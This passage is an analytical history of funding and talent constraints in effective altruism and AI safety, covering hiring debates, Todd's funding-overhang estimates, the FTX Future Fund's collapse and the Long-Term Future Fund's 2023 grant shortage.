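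The applicant complained mainly about the movement's message, which they had understood to be that it was desperate for people and that more donations would not help. After so many rejections, they felt that the message had only ever been meant for other, more capable people.

Another applicant replied that in 2018 they had spent about 100 hours on applications and another 175 studying machine learning for a fellowship at OpenAI, which turned them down after more than six months. They won a place on the FHI programme that had rejected the first applicant. They could afford the search because they had more than $10,000 in savings and could have moved back in with their parents. Employers that recruit this way lose some good people who cannot afford to wait.

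None of the 20 positions the first applicant applied for was a technical AI safety research job. Most were in operations, project management, grant-making or biosecurity. The account is good evidence that able generalists were plentiful, but weak evidence about the supply of people who could do original research on AI safety.

*An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* proposed testing the claim that talent was the constraint one employer at a time, by checking whether each could find the skilled people it wanted, whether it had many good candidates, and whether lack of money stopped it from hiring. In Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round, for example, more than 100 applicants had strong CVs and shared the organisation's aims. Open Philanthropy offered 17 of them a three-month trial and hired five. It concluded that the pool of talent was strong but that its own ability to use it was weak.

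A large pool of applicants does not rule out a shortage if the best candidates are far better than the rest, as in Todd's example of academic science. 80,000 Hours cited estimates that researchers' output can vary a hundredfold. But employers can only act on differences they can detect, and Open Philanthropy needed a two-month trial to do so. Some of the people it rejected based on their applications may have been as good as those it hired.

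Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford) helped to run Rethink Charity and Rethink Priorities, two organisations in the movement. Commenting on 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018), he said he was much shorter of money and management capacity than of good applicants, and would not have given up hundreds of thousands of dollars for a hire. He wondered whether he was less picky than other employers, better at attracting people, or wrong about how good his applicants were. Todd suspected Hurford should be pickier. Jon Behar's experience at The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes giving to the global poor, matched Hurford's. Neither man was recruiting mainly for AI safety.

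The most useful exchange under that post was about what happens to the person who just misses out. Suppose candidate A would produce $500,000 of value a year in a job and candidate B, the runner-up, $400,000. If A had not applied, the employer would have hired B, so A's application is worth $100,000 a year to the employer. But if B does equally valuable work elsewhere, the world gains the full $500,000 a year. If B has a probability *p* of finding such work and otherwise contributes nothing, A's application is worth $100,000 + *p* × $400,000 a year to the world.

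The commenter who made this argument had once assumed that *p* was close to 1, and thought others in the movement still did. By October 2018, the commenter thought B was more likely than not to end up unemployed for a long time, or to stay in an ordinary job and donate a modest amount. If *p* were 0.4, A's application would be worth $260,000, about half the usual estimate. Nobody in the discussion had data on *p*, though the pseudonymous applicant's account suggests that *p* was low for some strong candidates. *p* would be higher for a machine-learning researcher with offers from several laboratories than for someone who wanted to work only for a small non-profit.

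### Different causes, different gaps

Part of the disagreement came from treating a whole movement as one labour market. Spartz (2018), in *"EA" doesn't have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps*, estimated the shortages separately:

| Cause | People needed | Money needed |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | about 10 | about $86 million |
| Animal rights | more than 100 | depends on whether one agrees with the main funder |
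| AI | about 50 | small |
| Organisations serving the whole movement | about 20 | depends on whether one agrees with the main funder |

Closing the gap in poverty funding would take 1,720 people earning to give and donating $50,000 each. In AI, according to Spartz, many projects were turning away even large funders. Usually, therefore, someone who cared most about poverty should donate, and someone who cared most about AI should look for a job in the field.

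Separating the causes was right, and it explains why Behar and the leaders in the main survey gave such different reports. The numbers are much less reliable. Spartz was least sure of the AI figure and gave no calculation for it. One reader pointed out that if the whole field had only about 50 people, filling a gap of 50 would double it. Another reported that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which did some AI work, was short of funding. Even when the overall funding gap is small, an organisation can have a large one if the main funders do not favour its approach.

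The figures for animal rights conflict with Todd's 2015 essay, which named factory farming as the main cause that was short of money. In September 2017, Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for farm animals, had explained the change by saying that the field was short of funding until Open Philanthropy began making grants about 18 months earlier, and that it was now shorter of people than of money. Bollard was describing the effect of his own budget, and another commenter thought that animal charities still struggled to hire because they paid so badly. If Bollard's account is right, one donor had changed the main shortage from money to people in less than two years, which is less time than most research training takes.

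### Too few assessors, managers or mentors

If organisations had both money and good applicants, something else had to be stopping them from hiring. Agarwalla (2020), in *Collection of constraints in EA*, listed posts that attributed the problem to weak networks, poor coordination of careers and people's reluctance to take risks. The most influential proposals concerned the people who choose projects, run teams and train newcomers.

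*EA is vetting-constrained* (Toon Alfrink, 2019) argued that established organisations had enough money, while new ones struggled because no grantmaker had time to find out whether they were any good. Alfrink cited a fund manager who seemed to know of no good organisation that lacked money and suggested that grant recipients spend it on childcare and better electronics. Alfrink thought it very unlikely that every established organisation was a better use of money than every new one, and argued that if funders hired more people to assess proposals, they could support more organisations, which would employ the rejected applicants.

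This would explain why money and talent could both go unused, but only if there was a supply of good proposals that nobody had assessed. Grantmakers who replied were not sure there was. Denise Melchin of the EA Meta Fund, which supported organisations that serve the movement, said it received only about 12 applications per round. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy thought the diagnosis pointed roughly in the right direction, but in her experience people often came with a vague idea and needed help refining it and turning it into a project. In AI safety, the 2015 FLI round had given some support to both views.

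A lack of managers would stop existing organisations from growing even if they could assess applicants perfectly. Each new employee needs supervision, and a director who supervises more people has less time for research or strategy. The surveys give this some support. The number of respondents who said their organisation would need more managers rose from 15 in 2017 to 20 in 2018, and the number for operations staff rose from 10 to 20. The 2018 figure for machine-learning expertise was 11. But most respondents were managers themselves, and people tend to notice the shortages they deal with every day.

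Shortages of this kind can ease. Agarwalla's list includes a 2019 account by Mathias Kirk Bonde of how the effective altruism movement had dealt with its lack of operations staff. Many skilled operations staff already worked outside the movement, and some needed only an introduction to it. Managers who can direct research on a problem that few people understand are harder to recruit from outside.

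A related shortage, of mentors, affects people before anyone hires them. One respondent to the 2017 survey thought plenty of people could eventually do the work, and that the difficulty was in "coming to trust and train people". A commenter on 80,000 Hours' 2018 post argued that organisations would take almost anyone who could lead a research group or run operations unaided, because such people need little supervision. The commenter thought organisations could accept only a fraction of the talented beginners, since even a senior researcher who did nothing but train others could not supervise dozens at once.

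On this account, the rejected applicants and the unfilled senior posts have the same cause. Beginners cannot get the experience they need for senior jobs, and without more people in those jobs there is nobody to train them. More applicants would make things worse for everyone already applying. More money helps only if it pays experienced people to teach, or pays for beginners to learn somewhere else, such as at a university or an established company.

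For AI strategy, the obstacle may have come even earlier. Carrick Flynn of FHI argued in 2017 that most policy research had to wait until a few people had untangled the basic questions, which he called disentanglement research. Until then, he thought, even extremely talented people could contribute little directly. If he was right, the field needed a handful of unusual thinkers before it could use many assessors, managers or mentors.

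### The correction of November 2018

80,000 Hours published *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* a few weeks after the survey, and accepted part of the blame for the confusion. It mainly conceded that problems are rarely short of talent in general. It now said that they lack specific skills, and advised people to name the skill. In AI, the missing skills were those of the four kinds of researcher, operator and policy expert described earlier.

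This change nearly reverses what a talent gap means for the average reader, since people had taken it as an invitation to help. Employers often have a gap because they need a rare combination of skills, so the gap may be evidence that most people cannot easily help. Most job applications have a 1 to 10 per cent chance of success. An organisation three times as likely as usual to accept each applicant would still reject 70 to 97 per cent of them.

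80,000 Hours also conceded that an organisation can value a recent hire highly without making hiring its top priority. By its own account, some of the shortages it had described were easing, as some posts that would have been hard to fill two years earlier now attracted so many good applicants that employers could not tell which were best.

80,000 Hours kept its advice. It still believed that large new funders, especially Open Philanthropy, had created a sudden demand after 2014 for people to fill certain roles, and that the supply had not caught up. It advised anyone who might fit one of those roles to try for it before considering earning to give, while keeping a good backup plan. For everyone else, it still considered earning to give a good option. It added that readers had focused too much on a few non-profits, when universities, governments and companies could employ far more people.

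The corrected claim fits the evidence better but is harder to test, because it is consistent with any number of rejected applicants. Testing it would require a list of particular jobs, how long each had stayed empty and what the employer was offering to pay. In May 2019, Behar suggested replacing the question about compensation with simpler ones, including how hard employers found it to fill their posts and how their salaries compared with the open market. The 2017 and 2018 surveys had not asked either question.

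## 2020 to November 2022: unspent billions and the FTX Future Fund

By the end of the employer surveys, money looked slightly scarcer than it had in 2017, and Todd had begun to wonder whether the trend he predicted in 2015 was reversing. No new donor on the scale of Good Ventures had appeared, so committed money was growing slowly and the number of people could catch up. Then technology shares and cryptocurrencies rose sharply. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd estimated how much money and how many people the movement had, and concluded that money had again grown faster than the number of people. He called the result a funding overhang, meaning that more money is committed to a cause than its people and organisations can currently spend well.

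### Counting the money and the people

Todd added up what donors seemed committed to giving, now or later, in billions of dollars.

| Donor | Amount | How Todd estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 90 per cent of Moskovitz's estimated wealth |
| Founders and staff of FTX | 16.5 | Mostly Sam Bankman-Fried's estimated wealth |
| GiveWell's other donors | 3.3 | $100 million a year, converted to a present value |
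| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2 | A guess that he thought could be far too low |
| Founders Pledge (entrepreneurs) | 0.8 | A quarter of the $3.1 billion pledged |
| Giving What We Can (mostly employees) | 0.5 | A fifth of the $2.3 billion pledged |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | A guess |
| Total | 46.1 | "Could easily be off by $10 billion" |

Two fortunes made up 85 per cent of the total, so errors in the smaller rows have little effect on it. One such error is in the GiveWell row, which should be $2.5 billion at the 4 per cent discount rate Todd gave.

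FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had started two years earlier. In April 2021, Forbes put his wealth at about $9 billion. In July, private investors bought shares in FTX at a valuation of $18 billion, and Forbes raised its estimate to $16.2 billion. Nearly half of the wealth in the FTX row had therefore appeared in three months. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80 per cent of its value, and that the founders owned so much of it that selling a large part would crash the price. The founders had not yet set up a foundation and were giving away only millions of dollars a year.

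He guessed that the movement had about $10 billion in 2015, which implies growth of about 37 per cent a year, much of it since 2020.

Todd based his estimate of the number of people in effective altruism on the movement's 2019 survey. From that survey, the research group Rethink Priorities had estimated that about 6,500 people were active, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4,700 to 10,000. It counted people as active if they rated their engagement at 3 or more out of 5, and as many as about 2,315 of them chose 4 or 5. Todd added 14 per cent for growth in 2020, which gave 7,400 active members and 2,600 committed ones. His six estimates of recent annual growth ranged from zero to 30 per cent, and he saw a reasonable chance that the movement had not grown at all in 2020.

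In the comments on *Is effective altruism growing?*, Todd admitted that he had at first mistaken the number of active members for the smaller number of committed members. $46.1 billion is about $6 million per active member, but almost $18 million per committed member.

These figures cover every cause the movement supported. One commenter cited Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, who estimated that about half of its money would go to global health and wellbeing and half to longtermism, which gives priority to the long-term future and includes AI safety. Another commenter asked for similar figures for AI safety alone and had seen none since 2017. The case for an overhang in AI safety therefore rested on inference from the movement's total wealth and on funders' impressions of the proposals they received.

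The movement was spending about $420 million a year, 60 per cent of it through Open Philanthropy. That is 0.9 per cent of the total, though Todd put it at just over 1 per cent. The percentage was low partly because much of the total was new wealth, including some created in July 2021, while the spending estimate dated from early 2020 and used Open Philanthropy's average for 2017 to 2019.

At a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders, the median respondent thought donors should give away 3 per cent a year, which would have been about $1.4 billion. One of Todd's readers, who expected transformative AI by around 2030, favoured about 10 per cent and worried that investment returns would still leave a large sum unspent when it was needed. Another thought the best rate might be zero, because better opportunities could appear later. A third replied that some grants are investments too, because they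 bring in more money and careful donors than the stock market would. Whether unspent money looks like sensible saving or an overhang may depend on whether someone expects to need it in fifty years or in ten.

Todd illustrated the overhang with numbers he called "semi-made-up". He supposed that donors would employ 30 per cent of the movement's people at $100,000 each, and compared that cost with the income the money could produce indefinitely at 2 per cent a year.

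| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Yearly income at 2 per cent | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| People | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Yearly cost of employing 30 per cent | $75 million | $225 million |
| Overhang per year | $125 million | $775 million |

The calculation leaves out every use of money except paying members of the movement. Todd accepted that donors could invest the surplus or fund outsiders such as academics, but he thought they would still miss some especially good opportunities that only people who deeply shared the movement's outlook could take.

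### The 2015 forecasts

In his essay for 80,000 Hours, Todd had expected donations from people earning to give to rise about tenfold in a couple of years. The 2021 figures do not separate these donors from others, but giving by the nearest equivalent group, GiveWell's donors excluding Open Philanthropy, grew far more slowly, from about $40 million in 2015 to $80 million in 2019 and perhaps $120 million in 2020. Members of Founders Pledge had increased their pledges almost fiftyfold, but Todd expected only a quarter of that money to go to causes the movement favoured.

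According to Fortune (2022), Bankman-Fried said that he had donated about half his salary from the trading firm Jane Street, where he worked after graduating in 2014. He then founded a trading company, Alameda Research, and recruited friends from the movement, intending to get rich and give most of the money away. If his fortune counts, earning to give had raised more than Todd predicted, but almost all the increase came from one company and hardly any of it had reached a charity.

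The forecast about Open Philanthropy was much more accurate. Its grants rose from around $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017. It then held them steady for several years while it reviewed its progress and built up its staff. Todd had calculated that it would need to give well over $400 million a year to use up its $8 billion. It passed that level in 2022, giving away $500 million by August, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022). By then the amount needed had risen, because Moskovitz's wealth had grown by nearly $3 billion a year on average between 2015 and 2021, more than ten times what Open Philanthropy was giving away.

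Todd had also doubted that the movement's ability to do direct work could grow tenfold in a few years. He was right, as staff numbers at its central organisations only roughly doubled between 2015 and 2021. But spending grew slowly too, from perhaps $160 million a year to $420 million. On his rough figures for active members, spending per person fell slightly, from $64,000 to $57,000. The imbalance between money and people had grown in donors' wealth, but hardly at all in their spending. This may be why founders could still find it hard to raise money while advisers wrote about a funding overhang.

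Overall, he forecast that people would become scarcer relative to money within two to five years, or between 2017 and 2020. By his later account, the number of people may have been catching up with the money for most of that period, and the two grew at similar rates in 2020. The forecast came true in 2021, slightly late and largely because of a boom in asset prices that he had not predicted. His more speculative argument, that the movement attracted people who could make a lot of money in finance, fits Bankman-Fried well.

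In 2021, Todd expected the overhang to last at least another five years. Most of it disappeared within sixteen months.

### What donors and workers were supposed to do about it

If money was plentiful, the movement needed ways to spend much more of it. Todd observed that most of its organisations could use at most tens of millions of dollars a year, and he wanted projects that could use $100 million or more. Such projects would need researchers to think of them, managers to run them and grantmakers to assess them. He would typically value an extra person good at one of these jobs as much as a new donor giving at least $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million.

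There were few such people, and it was not clear how to find more. Todd recalled, without being sure of the details, that an incubator for projects on the long-term future had closed partly because its organisers thought there were too few potential founders. The lack of leaders also limited the jobs available to everyone else. Even with billions unspent, he estimated from a quick count of advertisements that there were about 240 supporting jobs a year for roughly 1,000 early-career members looking for that kind of work, or about four people per job.

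Earning to give looked less attractive because the money FTX created reduced the value of further donations, though Todd thought FTX was arguably a huge vindication of the idea. A commenter asked whether he would advise people earning more than $1 million a year to leave for entry-level work in the movement. Todd replied that someone who earned that much and did not expect a much higher income should seriously consider direct work, and spend several months exploring it without risking their current job. He thought smaller donors could still help by backing projects too small for Open Philanthropy to consider, or by saving their money until funding was scarcer.

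With $46 billion now available, readers also returned to Naik's 2014 question of why organisations didn't pay more. Todd's impression was that many already paid well, and that doubling salaries might enlarge the talent pool by about 10 per cent. He gave the example of ten employees who each cost $100,000 and produce $1 million of value.

| Change in pay | Staff | Payroll | Value produced | Value minus payroll |
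|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $1 million | $10 million | $9 million |
| Everyone's pay doubles | 11 | $2.2 million | $11 million | $8.8 million |
| Everyone's pay rises by 20 per cent | 11 | $1.32 million | $11 million | $9.68 million |

In this example, hiring an eleventh employee is worthwhile if it requires raising pay by less than about 80 per cent. Todd doubted that a 20 per cent rise would be enough at 80,000 Hours, where he thought salary was a key factor in fewer than a fifth of candidates' decisions. This is weak evidence because it covers only people who considered an offer, and those who needed a higher salary may never have applied.

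One commenter pointed out that if most members really did not care about money, the programmers and consultants among them would be giving away more than half their income, but far fewer did. Another, a former junior doctor, found it odd that a movement so fond of basic economics rejected it on pay, after years of complaining that it could not find staff. He also admitted that he would struggle to defend to his former patients a comfortable life at a billionaire's expense. Todd's main remaining worry was similar, that people dislike charities that pay high salaries. He thought the movement had earned trust because its members lived modestly in order to donate.

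The critics had the better case on modest pay rises. Todd agreed that some organisations were probably underpaying, and in his own example a 20 per cent rise is worthwhile if it attracts one more good employee. But a large increase was risky, because nobody had measured how applicants responded to pay and because salaries are harder to cut than to raise.

### Looking for things to fund

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI and rationality, was one of the recommenders whose assessments determined how the Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its money in 2021. He reported that he had struggled to find applications worth funding. This is more direct evidence of an overhang than Todd's totals, because he read the proposals and had money to give away. But it is one person's judgement of the people who applied, and a recommender with different views on AI might have found more worth funding.

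Commenters on Todd's article disagreed about whether good ideas were going unfunded. One took a Facebook post by Eliezer Yudkowsky to mean that every really good opportunity he knew of already had money or could get it quickly. Another doubted that even the best-known people in the field could get money for a strange or speculative project that donors found hard to assess. Both could be right, because a donor who has funded every proposal they understand will think that good projects have run out, even if some of the proposals they don't understand are good.

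The FTX Future Fund, launched in February 2022, was an attempt to spend faster. It was the grantmaking arm of the FTX Foundation and got most of its money from Bankman-Fried and other senior people at FTX. Anyone could propose a project through its open call, and its regranting programme gave chosen individuals budgets to make grants at their discretion.

Regranting was a response to the shortage of people to assess proposals, a shortage Alfrink had identified in 2019. A small central team cannot know every promising student or researcher, but a hundred regrantors with their own budgets can each fund people they know without waiting for a committee. But they may fund their friends, or back a project that several better-informed people have already turned down. Regrantors also choose from their own networks, so the programme could do more for a newcomer in Berkeley than for an equally good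 one elsewhere.

According to Rise Together Ventures, a small blog, the FTX Foundation had committed up to $1 billion for 2022, and the Future Fund's website showed grants of about $132 million. This was fast for a new funder, given that Open Philanthropy had been giving about $30 million a year when Todd wrote his 2015 essay. But AI safety was only one of the causes the Future Fund supported, so the total is a poor guide to what safety researchers received. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and supports its local groups, had received nearly $14 million by August 2022, equal to about a tenth of the total on the website.

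By the spring of 2022, effective altruists were arguing about how the money was affecting their movement. *EA and the current funding situation*, an essay from that period, described the money as both an enormous responsibility and an incredible opportunity, and called for "judicious ambition", which meant keeping both in mind.

The two fortunes behind most of Todd's total moved in opposite directions. Forbes put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion in mid-2022, up from $16.2 billion a year earlier, according to the blog Measure is unceasing (2022). Technology shares had fallen, and Open Philanthropy said that spring that its assets were down 40 per cent. This left the movement more dependent on Bankman-Fried's fortune, the riskier of the two.

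### November 2022

In early November, FTX's customers became worried about whether it had enough capital and tried to withdraw billions of dollars. The Future Fund's leaders resigned on 10 November and warned that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, by which time Bankman-Fried's fortune was almost entirely gone.

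Grantees who had been promised money but not paid suffered first. Some projects could wait for another funder, but researchers who had left a job or signed a lease because of a grant needed to replace the income immediately, as did organisations that had hired staff. All of them were approaching the same few remaining funders at once.

Grantees who had already been paid faced a different risk, known as clawback. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's administrators recover certain payments it made before it collapsed. Gifts are especially exposed if the company was already insolvent, because it received nothing of equal value in return. The federal rule reaches back two years, and the Future Fund was nine months old, so all its grants fell within that period. Careful grantees therefore had to consider setting aside money they had planned to spend, possibly for years.

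People who had changed careers had no promise of funding to enforce. In 2021, a commenter warned Todd that readers would remember the headline about abundant funding, forget how volatile cryptocurrency was, and might make decisions they would regret. Todd agreed that the question was worth thinking about, but said he was more worried that people were not being ambitious enough. In 2022, he still doubted that talk of an overhang had led anyone into the wrong career. That was harder to believe once the money was gone, because someone who had left a well-paid job to do grant-funded research could lose their income just as the movement had more need of donations from people with salaries like their old one. 80,000 Hours published changes to its advice in May 2023, six months after the collapse.

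The movement was also poorer for reasons unrelated to FTX. Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, confirmed that its available capital had fallen over the year, but said public estimates exaggerated the fall. *Measure is unceasing* recorded Moskovitz's reply that Bloomberg's estimate of $11.3 billion was close but left out about $3 billion already held in foundations. That made about $14.3 billion in all, compared with Open Philanthropy's potential assets of about $14 billion in 2020, before the boom.

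Commenters first estimated that the movement's wealth had fallen by 70 per cent since Todd's 2021 article, then revised this to about 55 per cent after Moskovitz's correction. The revised estimate still included $2 billion for the FTX team. Without that money, the total in Todd's table is about $19 billion, nearly 60 per cent less than in 2021. FTX accounts for about three fifths of the loss, and the decline in Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth accounts for most of the rest.

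The overhang in Todd's illustration is even more sensitive than the total, because it is the difference between two large and uncertain numbers. With $20 billion instead of $50 billion, the yearly income falls from $1,000 million to $400 million, while employing the same people still costs $225 million. The overhang shrinks from $775 million a year to $175 million. If salaries had also doubled, as some readers wanted, it would have become a shortfall of $50 million a year, even with $20 billion remaining.

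### Could the field use the money, and did the money exist?

FTX's failure does not show that the talk of an overhang had been wrong, because whether researchers could use several billion dollars well does not depend on whether Bankman-Fried had the money.

The best evidence that they would have struggled is the fall in the funding bar. In 2022, Todd stopped using the word "overhang" because it suggests that money above some correct amount is useless. He preferred to ask how good a project had to be to get funded. Around 2015, GiveWell's weakest recommended charities did about 10 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to very poor people. That figure fell to 7 in 2021 and rose to 8 in 2022. For work on the long-term future, which included AI safety, he guessed that a bar of 10 units in 2015 had fallen to 2 at the peak of the boom and recovered to 3. On these figures, the boom cut the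 value of the last dollar by 30 per cent in global health and by 80 per cent in long-term work.

The second set of numbers is little more than an impression, but the contrast is plausible. A malaria charity can use extra money to buy more nets, but a research field also needs another good researcher and someone to supervise them. Todd's guess also implies that extra money at the peak was still about a fifth as useful as it had been before. Many readers took the word "overhang" to mean something much stronger.

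The Future Fund might have provided better evidence. Its grants showed that a new funder with an open call and many regrantors could find people willing to take more than $100 million within months. Showing that the field had used the money well would have required comparing the results with those of grants made under a higher bar, but the Future Fund closed before most projects could have produced any results. Its collapse also disrupted the projects, so a grantee's failure to finish is weak evidence that the original grant was a mistake.

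Todd had already pointed out that estimates of the founders' wealth applied the price investors had paid for a small part of FTX to the whole company, and that the founders could not have sold their shares at that price. He treated this as a risk of losing value, as with any volatile asset, and did not consider that the exchange might be using its customers' money. *FTX Crisis*, written as events unfolded, reported credible claims that FTX had invested customers' deposits without their consent, and expected tens of thousands of people to suffer from the loss. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

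Fraud by a funder and a fall in the value of its assets call for different precautions. Diversifying would have protected some of Good Ventures' wealth from the fall in technology shares, and grantees could have limited their exposure to FTX by asking for cash up front. But having the cash would not have protected them from clawback. Few grantees could have investigated the accounts of a private company based in the Bahamas, and even professional investors had failed to spot the fraud.

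Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy were still giving away about $700 million a year by Inside Philanthropy's estimate, with global health the largest recipient. But AI safety had lost its second large source of philanthropic money, the FTX Future Fund, and many of the people that money had attracted were now applying to Open Philanthropy.

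## November 2022 to 2024: small projects run short of money

After FTX collapsed, the clearest shortage of money was among people asking for small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which backed individuals and new projects, received 211 applications in 2020, or about 18 a month. In *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported an average of 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. The fund spent about $1 million a month that spring. On 3 July it had $992,870 left, enough for one more month, and had put on hold roughly the weakest 40 per cent of the grants that met its standard.

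These grants fit the definition of a funding constraint almost exactly, because the fund's own assessors thought the projects were worth paying for.

The shortage came partly from falling donations and partly from a decision by funders. Open Philanthropy had supplied 40 to 45 per cent of the fund's money in 2022, and the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked there. After the Future Fund closed, both organisations wanted small projects to have a more independent source of support. In the summer of 2023, EA Funds announced that Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grants with a temporary match, paying $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. Donations were about $120,000 a month, which the match would raise to $360,000. At that level, the fund expected to turn down about $640,000 a month of projects it wanted to support.

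The public appeal helped. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager who posts as Linch (2023), reported on 13 September that donors had given or firmly promised $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. The fund could spend about $550,000 a month, and he no longer considered it very short of money, though it could still use more. Donors had used up the match by 21 December. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) wrote in their report *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund's bar for grants had peaked around September and then returned to roughly its level of early 2023.

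The worst of the shortage therefore lasted only a few months, but grants were much harder to get for nearly a year. The fund accepted 37 per cent of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, and 19 per cent over the next eleven months. Its payments fell from about $760,000 a month to $490,000.

### What fell below the bar

Fund managers scored each application from −5 to +5, and the fund approved it if the average score was high enough. The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 by August. A threshold of 2.5 would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants the fund made in 2022 before the increase.

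To show donors what their money would fund, the Long-Term Future Fund ranked six months of real applications by score and wrote fictional grants based on them.

| Money available for six months | Score needed | A grant the fund would add at this level |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning to spend a year on a new way of interpreting models |
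| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher for nine months |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer scientist whose earlier training grant had produced no substantial results to try another kind of research |
| $10 million | Lower than ever before | $75,000 for a master's degree in conflict and security, concentrating on AI and geopolitics |

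On this evidence, losing the last few million dollars did little harm. A funder could reasonably turn down the third and fourth examples even when money was plentiful. Cutting the budget from $5 million to $1 million would have done much more harm. The ranking is rough, however, because the managers carefully scored only the applications close to the threshold.

Three months later, the Long-Term Future Fund published a second fictionalised list, this time of applications it had narrowly rejected. In it, a software engineer with seven years' experience at prominent technology companies wanted $50,000 for six months of retraining in AI safety. A doctoral student needed $100,000 to finish a degree after changing topic to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A recent master's graduate asked for $7,000 to turn a project on how AI models learn social norms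 into a paper.

Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, said that grants just above the bar looked much like these, with no sharp drop in quality around the threshold, although there had been one in the past. This suggests that a little more money would have bought work almost as good as what the fund was already supporting. Nobody had yet compared the scores with results, so it was unclear how good that work was. EA Funds was still arranging for outsiders to evaluate its past grants, and it was asking for donations when it published these lists.

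Some of the best applicants came from SERI MATS, a programme that pairs trainee alignment researchers with experienced mentors. The fund had contributed $316,000 to it in 2022. In August 2023 Oliver Habryka, another fund manager, said that many of its participants were now applying for money to continue their research, and that their applications were urgent and better than usual. He considered the next $1.3 million of grants among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, but was unsure about the value of funding beyond about $2 million. These sums were small by the standards of the field's largest funder.

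Applicants could not easily wait for donations to recover. Parikh guessed that $100 that August was worth as much to the fund as $140 three months later. A commenter found this hard to believe and asked why the fund did not pay researchers part of their grants immediately and the rest when more money arrived. If delaying payments really brought such a large gain, he would rather pay 14 researchers in instalments than 10 in full up front.

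Linch replied that working alone on a twelve-month grant was already difficult. With only three months of funding, many people would spend much of that time looking for another job, and some would leave for universities or companies. He also doubted Parikh's figures and pointed out that the fund could not plan around larger donations that nobody had promised. Instalments might have helped some grantees, but a field that relies on short grants will lose people during a funding gap that an established employer could cover from its reserves.

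### A fund short of grantmakers

Bergal, who had announced that she would step down as chair, also described a staffing problem. Between 2020 and the year to March 2023, annual applications had roughly quadrupled and the number of grants had risen from 34 to 263. But the assessors still mostly worked part-time, typically for three to ten hours a week alongside demanding jobs. Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds, which also ran three other funds.

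The median applicant waited 29 days for a decision. Bergal thought the fund had become less reliable since FTX failed, because applications had increased and each decision was harder and had more at stake. She had also slowed decisions herself, because she assigned applications, tracked deadlines and gave a second opinion on most proposals that only one other manager had read.

Some of the delay came from her decision to accept applications at any time instead of in three rounds a year, which she still thought was right. The change brought in good projects that other funders missed, but it also meant that part-time assessors had to meet hundreds of separate deadlines.

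Hiring was difficult because the people best able to judge alignment research usually preferred to do it. Bergal was also not convinced that they should give up research time to assess grants, which made her a poor recruiter. Less expert assessors sometimes missed a strong proposal or a serious objection, so she felt she had to read the whole application again.

A former fund manager thought funders should hire assessors with more time, even if they had less expertise. In her experience, busy assessors relied on their own networks and other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. Busy assessors also preferred individuals to ambitious new organisations, which took longer to assess. If she was right, the lack of staff affected which projects ranked highest as well as how long applicants waited.

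More money alone would have let the fund pay for the projects it had on hold, but it would have helped much less with promising applicants the fund didn't know and had no time to investigate.

### Counting the field's money

In 2023, Stephen McAleese tried to estimate total spending on AI safety. He counted only work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, leaving out subjects such as privacy and fairness. He added up the main philanthropic funds' grants from public databases, subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid counting that money twice. He made rough estimates for the other sources.

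| Source | Spending in 2022, or in a typical year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73 million | Grant database |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million | Grants from February to August 2022, some of which it may never have paid |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7 million | Published grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5 million | About half of its total grants |
| AI companies | $32 million | Estimated cost of four companies' safety teams, with a range of $19 million to $54 million |
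| Universities | $1 million | A cautious guess, excluding work paid for by the funds above |
| Individual donors | $2 million | A guess, including members of Giving What We Can |

These figures are now out of date because Coefficient Giving's safety spending grew quickly after 2024. They were also uncertain when McAleese published them. Open Philanthropy's total rises and falls partly because its database assigns a multi-year grant to the year it was made. For example, an $11 million grant in 2021 was for five years of work. The Long-Term Future Fund's public list leaves out grantees who asked for privacy, who received about 11 per cent of its money.

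The company figure is weaker still. McAleese guessed the size of each safety team, multiplied it by a typical salary, and doubled the result to cover other costs. He thought the total was probably too low because it allowed little for computing power. The figure for universities depends almost entirely on what counts as safety research, and his estimates ran from $220,000 to $64 million. For 2023 he added $10 million, half the two-year budget of a new programme at America's National Science Foundation. Open Philanthropy had supplied $5 million of the programme's $20 million.

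Still, much of the money in the table came from one funder. Open Philanthropy supplied 48 per cent of the $152 million total, or 61 per cent of the $120 million that remains without FTX. Among the three surviving philanthropic funds, its share was 86 per cent.

The table also shows why people applying for small grants could run out of money even though the field's total spending had grown from about $9 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million. The Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging about $38,000. Checking a small application from a stranger can take as long as checking a large one from an organisation the assessor already knows. A funder with few staff will therefore give out more money by making large grants to familiar organisations.

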